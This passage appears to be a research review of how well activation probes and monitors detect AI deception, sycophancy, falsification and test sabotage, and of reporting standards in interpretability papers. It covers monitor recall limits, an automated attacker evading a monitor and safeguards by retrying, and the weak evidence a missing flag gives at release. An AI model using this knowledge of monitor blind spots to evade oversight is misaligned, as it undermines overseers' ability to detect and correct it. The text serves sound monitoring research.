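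On held-out examples from the training distribution, the best probes had AUROCs of 1.000 for deception, 0.996 for high stakes and 0.976 for sycophancy. On new datasets, the best scores were 0.706 on the Roleplaying deception dataset, 0.774 on real conversations labelled by stakes, and 0.879 on false claims about arithmetic. A second deception dataset gave 0.992, but it had only 54 examples and, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive versions of each answer were identical and only the system prompt differed.

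Bajwa and Poesio don't report recall at a fixed false positive rate because they say monitoring depends on ranking. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.706 corresponds to a recall of about 6% at a 1% false positive rate, and 0.774 to about 10%. Apollo's AUROC of 0.964 would correspond to a recall of 59%.

They suggest that the gap arises because earlier work used larger models. For high stakes, the earlier study reported about 0.96 with a 70-billion-parameter model, while their comparable probe scored 0.755 on the same conversations. But the earlier study also measured the effect of size, and found 0.887 with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 with 70 billion. A difference of 0.03 can't explain a gap of 0.2 unless size matters much more on this dataset than it did in that comparison. Other differences, such as which tokens the probe reads, probably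 contributed.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports recall at fixed false positive rates. It replayed the records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model's activations. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Because the activations came from a model reading the record, these probes detect deception described in a text, not an intention inside the model that deceived.

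Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations match probes to the threats they expect, because a probe for one kind of deception can miss another kind. Each probe then needs its own recall figure.

### Training on a handful of positives

Rare behaviours leave few positive examples to learn from. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested spam and dishonesty probes trained with 1 to 10 positive examples. It compared adding an equal number of negatives with adding all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

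For the five best probes, using all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. It also raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains nearly disappeared. On text messages, which the spam probes had not seen in training, using all the negatives lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 3 points. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

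These results are useful for training, but "reliable" in the title is too strong. The tests needed many more positives than the training did, so a developer with only three real cases cannot run such tests. If a probe catches three out of three independent positives, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a lower 95% bound on its recall of only 37%. The probe would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show a recall of at least 90%.

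### Review, blocking and release

If a monitor is used only to decide which conversations people read first, it only needs to rank them. It doesn't need calibrated probabilities or a fixed threshold, because reviewers start at the top and stop when they run out of time. A precision of 0.8% may be acceptable, because it is about 82 times the base rate. The number to report is how many true cases appear among the top-ranked conversations that reviewers have time to read.

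Anthropic uses a different method, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude is asked to assess the conversation and give it a priority for human review. At a 1% false positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed.

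Blocking an output affects a user every time the monitor is wrong, so it requires a threshold fixed in advance and a false positive rate measured on real traffic and on benign requests that resemble harmful ones. The precision needed depends on the intervention. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, describe a hypothetical deepfake detector whose precision is 47.6% when 1% of calls are fraudulent and 8.3% when 0.1% are. Either precision might justify an extra identity check, but 8.3% would hardly justify cutting off the call. They also point out that a correct alarm does not prevent the loss if it comes after the victim has paid.

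Attackers can also try again after a block. In one of Kramár and colleagues' experiments, an automated attacker got past both the monitor and the model's own safeguards on 26% of single attempts. If every request had a 26% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The true figure is lower if some requests fail every time, but recall on single attempts still overstates the protection against a persistent attacker.

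Clearing a model for release is the most demanding use of a monitor, because it relies on the absence of a flag as evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is sabotaging its tests, and a probe with a 1% false positive rate doesn't flag it. If the probe's recall for this kind of sabotage is 90%, the probability falls to 2.5%. If its recall is 20%, the probability is still 17%, and if its recall is 1%, the probability stays at 20%. An evaluator who doesn't know the recall can't tell which probability is right. Repeating the test on a hundred more runs doesn't help if the probe misses this kind of sabotage every time.

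Measuring recall by checking a random sample of unflagged traffic is impractical when missed cases are this rare. In the million conversations above, the probe misses 17 cases among about 990,000 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would find 0.17 cases on average. Researchers have to measure recall on cases where they know the behaviour occurred, for instance because they trained a model to produce it. The result applies to real cases only to the extent that they resemble the test cases.

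Anthropic does not rely on the absence of warnings from its own tools in this way. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

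## What published probing papers report and leave out

No review seems to have counted how often papers on probes and steering vectors report seeds, intervals or corrections for multiple tests. Two audits of interpretability research have counted related omissions.

### Two audits

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, searched ten papers, two of them on probing, for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. For example, a researcher who erases a direction and sees behaviour change has to assume that the erasure removed the target concept and nothing else. A single coder checked the papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers presented a measure, such as the effect of removing a component, as causal support without separately stating any assumptions.

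A second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, also found no section on assumptions. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result, but it was almost inevitable. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and an abstract can't contain such a section. The evidence for missing sections therefore comes from the ten papers in the first audit, which Lin and Liu picked deliberately and do not offer as an estimate for the whole field. In the second audit, 19 or 26 papers substituted a measure for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements.

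A second paper, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026), audited five studies that switch off one feature of a sparse autoencoder and measure how much the model's output changes. A feature is active on many tokens, and researchers usually measure the effect on the token where it is most active, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël matched features between six autoencoders that Google had released for one model. For any two of them, only 30% to 48% of the matched features were most active on the same token. In six autoencoders that Noël trained for a controlled comparison, the choice of token accounted for 67% of the variance in measured effects, more than the features and the autoencoders combined.

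In the sections Noël reviewed, four of the five studies did not state which token they used. (The paper's conclusion says that none did, but its table lists a single hand-picked token for one study.) Papers also rarely state whether they divide the effect by the size of the change to the activations. Noël compared an autoencoder's rarest features with similar features of a random autoencoder. The ratio of their effects was 0.68 without the division and 1.69 with it, and both 95% intervals excluded 1, so the choice reversed the conclusion.

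Noël stresses that the audit records only what papers state, and that researchers may have applied controls without describing them. An earlier draft of Noël's own paper also left out the token.

### Six recent papers

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's activations on one of nine sentences, then compared how well a probe and the model itself could identify that sentence. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) searched twelve models for attention heads that matter both when a model agrees with a user's false belief and when it judges false statements. The table compares these two papers with four discussed earlier. The six papers were hand-picked, so they show what papers can report, but not how often papers do so.

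| Paper | Selection and data splits | Null or control | Seeds, intervals and corrections | Different test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Best setting on two seeds, scored on a third; main setting chosen after seeing all results | Shuffled labels; untrained networks | Standard deviation over three seeds; Holm | New sentences, with and without numbering |
| Pandey | Top-ranked heads on two tasks with different questions | Permutations within layers; random heads with matched output size | Bootstrap intervals; Benjamini-Hochberg | Sycophancy probe tested on lying |
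| Cho and colleagues | Five folds, grouped by question | Random and orthogonal vectors | Three seeds for probes, one for steering; Bonferroni | Other datasets |
| Luo and colleagues | Strength matched on KL divergence | Three kinds of control vector, 320 of each | Significance threshold fixed in advance; Holm | Prompts where the user is right |
| Gao and colleagues | Vectors fixed while answer letters change | Five random vectors, with seeds listed | Spread over the five vectors | Reassigned letters; free text |
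| Kramár and colleagues | Best of 100 seeds on validation data | Linear probe; prompted Gemini | Intervals over seeds for probes, over prompts for Gemini | Long prompts; jailbreaks |

Rubin and colleagues report a probe accuracy of 98.3% at an early stage of training, when the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). They disclose that they chose the setting after looking at the full range of results. A lucky choice can't explain an accuracy so far above chance, but the choice does affect the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. The fully trained model's own accuracy was 89.6% when they added the vector at the first layer and 37.7% when they added it at layer 6.

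They also reported a failed control. With no added vector, the probe should have been right 11.1% of the time, but on the trained model it was right 14.3% (p = 0.014). They could not explain this, so they drew no conclusion about how training changes the way the signal spreads through the text. The paper lists the exact public checkpoints it used but does not mention releasing its code.

Pandey's paper shows why readers need to know which null a p-value refers to. For each task, Pandey kept about $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads, so two random selections would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, the two related tasks shared 13 of 15. Related tasks shared 12 to 25 times as many heads as chance, but unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment or topic, also shared four to seven times as many as chance. Related tasks therefore shared roughly two to six times as many heads as unrelated ones,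 which is still a clear difference but much smaller than the difference from random selection.

### What the error bars cover

A standard deviation over seeds measures different things depending on what the seed changes. Cho and colleagues used t-tests across three seeds for their main probe comparisons. Each seed only divides the same questions differently, so these tests provide little evidence about how the probes would compare on new questions. For steering, they used one seed and relied on the large number of test questions.

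Gao and colleagues used only five random vectors, but they reported how much the result depended on each. In their standard test, the standardised effect ranged from 4.84 to 5.06, so the choice of vector made little difference.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first compared its chosen attention heads with one random set of heads, then with eight more. In OLMo 1B, the random sets' effects differed by about 1 percentage point, and the first set was typical. In Pythia 1B, the effect depended heavily on the random seed used to pick the set. The paper concludes that one seed is enough when the random set has a small effect, and that at least five are necessary when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign. This rule is risky because the first random set could have a small effect by chance, and a researcher following the rule would then test no others.

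*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tests how well tools built on one model work on another, and gives two intervals for each result. The first is computed by resampling pairs of models as if they were independent. The second is computed by resampling the models themselves, and is two to three times as wide. Ten models, for example, make 90 ordered pairs, but each model appears in 18 of them, so one unusual model affects many pairs. A result four standard errors from zero under the first method could be 1.3 to 2 standard errors from zero under the second. The paper uses the wider intervals throughout.

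The paper also shows that results from very little data can be unstable. Each experiment was repeated with five seeds, which changed the prompts as well as the data splits. In one experiment with ten questions, average recovery ranged from 14% to 65% across seeds.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) lists its steering strengths but says only that they were chosen empirically, based on the overall quality of the steered outputs. Another researcher could reuse these values but could not apply the same selection rule to a new model. The paper also checked a second seed, which gave broadly similar concepts but a different number of vectors.

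Error rates at a fixed threshold matter most for monitoring. Kramár and colleagues report them because they were building a monitor for a product. Pandey describes the shared heads as a research tool, not a deployable monitor. Probes trained on sycophancy detected lying with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth.

### What released data can reveal

Abdelnabi and Salem published a probe in 2025 that detected signs of test awareness in the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B with 95.1% accuracy. *PRISM* (2026) reanalysed their released data and found that a classifier that only counted words reached 96.5% on the same sentences. Its strongest features were "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". This is not very surprising, because a language model had labelled the sentences by reading them, but it means the probe's accuracy is no evidence that Qwen3-32B represents test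 awareness beyond the words in those sentences.

*PRISM* also found two problems in the code that split the data. Of the 685 positive test examples, 194 appeared word for word in the training data. And for 676 of all 1,370 test examples, the other version of the same prompt was in the training data. These problems don't explain the word classifier's score, which was still 96.0% after *PRISM* fixed both, but they could inflate a probe's score. The reanalysis does not test Abdelnabi and Salem's main claim, that steering along the probe's direction changes whether the model complies with requests.

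Readers could not have found the duplicates from the original paper's description of its method. The released data and code made the criticism possible, so a paper that releases them may look worse than one that releases nothing. Noël similarly argues that such releases should count in researchers' favour.

### Proposed standards

Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies. They say researchers should compare a probe with control tasks, use the simplest probe that works, test causal relevance by erasure or patching, show results for all layers as well as the best one, distinguish what a probe can decode from what the model uses causally, and check stability across seeds and data splits.

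*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow for interpretability in general. Researchers first specify what they want to explain, which explanations they allow and how they measure error. They then report how much error the best explanation leaves and whether other explanations fit equally well. They also report how uncertain the result is, how it compares with nulls such as random networks, and what kind of claim it supports.

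Liang and colleagues make four recommendations for claims that internal signals add information to a model's outputs:

1. Report how both probes were fitted and when training stopped, and choose the score for that decision in advance.
2. State the null and its assumptions, and fit the probe to null data in the same way as to real data.
3. Say exactly what the outputs and the internal signals contain. A list of sorted probabilities, for instance, no longer shows which class each belongs to.
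4. Measure how often the complete decision rule gives false positives, and how often it detects effects of a relevant size.

They add that following all four does not guarantee a correct conclusion.

| | Barez and colleagues | *Dead Salmons* | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Control tasks | Random networks, shuffled labels and others | Any stated null, fitted in the same way |
| Stability | Seeds and data splits | Seeds, datasets, checkpoints and analysis choices | Not listed |
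| Causal claims | Erasure or patching | State the scope and the alternatives | Not listed |
| Power | Not listed | Not listed | Detection rate for relevant effects |
| Calibration | Not listed | Not listed | Indirectly, through the score |
| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Base rate | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

All three lists include testing against a null and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. Liang and colleagues come closest to addressing calibration, because they recommend selecting probes by a proper score, such as cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. None of the lists includes a correction for searching many layers, although *Dead Salmons* discusses missing corrections elsewhere in the text. A paper could also meet every item without reporting how many false alarms its probe would raise in real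 traffic, partly because the lists address scientific claims about networks rather than monitors.

Barez and colleagues recognise this difference. They consider probes appropriate for early detection, or triage before further analysis, but not for judging a model's safety. The causal test they require would be unnecessary for triage.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a shared platform where researchers can collect and revise replications, negative results and criticisms, which often get lost in forum threads and private messages. Guidelines would develop from what proves useful on the platform instead of starting as a fixed list. A separate system would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. To motivate the proposal, they cite two peer-reviewed studies, published in 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations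 of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods prevented a direct comparison.

Lan and colleagues give early examples of guidelines that overlap with the other lists. They recommend testing on held-out distributions, reporting negative cases, running each method on null baselines and following probes with causal interventions. The platform would suit a small finding like the duplicates in *PRISM*, which doesn't warrant a new paper but changes how people should read an earlier paper. They acknowledge that the platform would be of little use unless many researchers took part.

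### Arguments against imposing standards

Some researchers worry that standards will stifle exploration. *Dead Salmons* exempts work that generates hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues think the field benefited from being informal in its early years. The exemption is reasonable as long as papers label their exploratory results. Noël's project shows why the label matters. Noël withdrew five claims and rejected two further explanations before publication. Every explanation that had held up on 96 text sequences failed on 384, although each had been statistically significant and had replicated across subsets of the data.

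*Dead Salmons* argues that a benchmark without a null or an uncertainty estimate can give spurious successes, in reply to the view that interpretability is engineering and usefulness on real tasks is test enough. For example, the test-awareness probe is 95.1% accurate, but a word counter does slightly better. A monitor that needs no causal explanation still has to beat a simple baseline on fresh data.

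*Dead Salmons* argues that many improved methods, such as probes with limited capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that better methods would do more good than better statistics. Noël's work supports the reply. Noël found a problem by working out where the variance came from, and the solution, measuring every autoencoder at the same token, takes one line of code. Liang and colleagues likewise needed both a different statistical test and a better training rule.

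The objection that people can complete checklists without understanding them is harder to answer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers "Yes" to the submission checklist question on whether it reports suitable error bars, and explains that figures showing means include confidence intervals based on the standard error. Readers can't tell from that answer whether the standard error is computed over prompts, models or seeds, and this choice can change the width of an interval by a factor of two or three.

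Meeting a numerical requirement can be just as uninformative. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a general guide for engineering and computer science, asks for at least ten seeds per configuration, or 30 if the effect is small. This is good advice for many kinds of experiment, but logistic regression with a standard penalty has a single best solution. A researcher who ran ten seeds on the same training data would get practically the same probe ten times and learn nothing about new prompts.

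Lan and colleagues respond that guidelines should set minimum requirements but never be the final test of a study's quality. Lin and Liu want conferences to add their disclosure rules to submission checklists, and say reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. It would also help to ask questions that need more than a "yes", such as what the researchers resampled, how many settings they tried and what result would have changed their conclusion.

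Limited compute is a weaker reason to skip controls for probes than for most of machine learning, since the usual probe controls take little compute. *Dead Salmons* adds that bootstrap intervals can reuse stored activations.

### Preregistration when experiments are cheap

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. In a medical trial this works partly because the data do not exist when the plan is published. Anyone can compute a public model's activations in minutes, so a researcher can try many analyses, register the one that worked and rerun it. When there is no real effect, 20 independent analyses at the 5% level have a 64% chance of giving at least one false positive.

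*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests that researchers who use language models to label data register their analysis, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The paper constructs two tasks in which the claimed effect does not exist, lets an opportunistic researcher search for prompts that seem to show the effect, and checks whether those prompts still seem to show it on the next model.

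A probe researcher could adapt this by registering the recipe for finding a direction, since a direction from one model has no fixed meaning in another. The recipe would include the prompts, the rule for choosing a layer, the controls and the success criterion. The researcher would have to wait for a new model with open weights, and a failure would be hard to interpret because that model might really differ from the old ones. Registration would protect against lucky searches but not against a badly designed test, since a recipe that exploits a flaw in the prompts could succeed on every model.

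A registered plan can still be wrong. Liang and colleagues fixed a rule for their main analysis before examining the confirmatory runs, and none of their 22 groups of models passed it. The rule used a default training setting that they later identified as a source of false gains. They left the original analysis unchanged and labelled the corrected analyses as later additions, so readers can see both.

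Noël kept a log of predictions and decision rules and marked the entries written after the fact. Before testing whether the shared-token method depended on how it selected tokens, Noël wrote down what would count as failure. With a different selection rule, the share of variance that the method was meant to remove stayed at 0.0% in one model but rose from 2.4% to 6.3% in the other. Noël reported both figures and conceded that the objection about token selection was partly right.

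Quick experiments also make preregistration less of a burden. A researcher who finds a mistake in a plan can register a corrected one and run it the same day. The main difficulty is getting fresh test data, because every look at a test set makes it less useful for confirming the next idea. A researcher can generate thousands of new prompts in an afternoon, but prompts from the old templates mostly repeat the old test.
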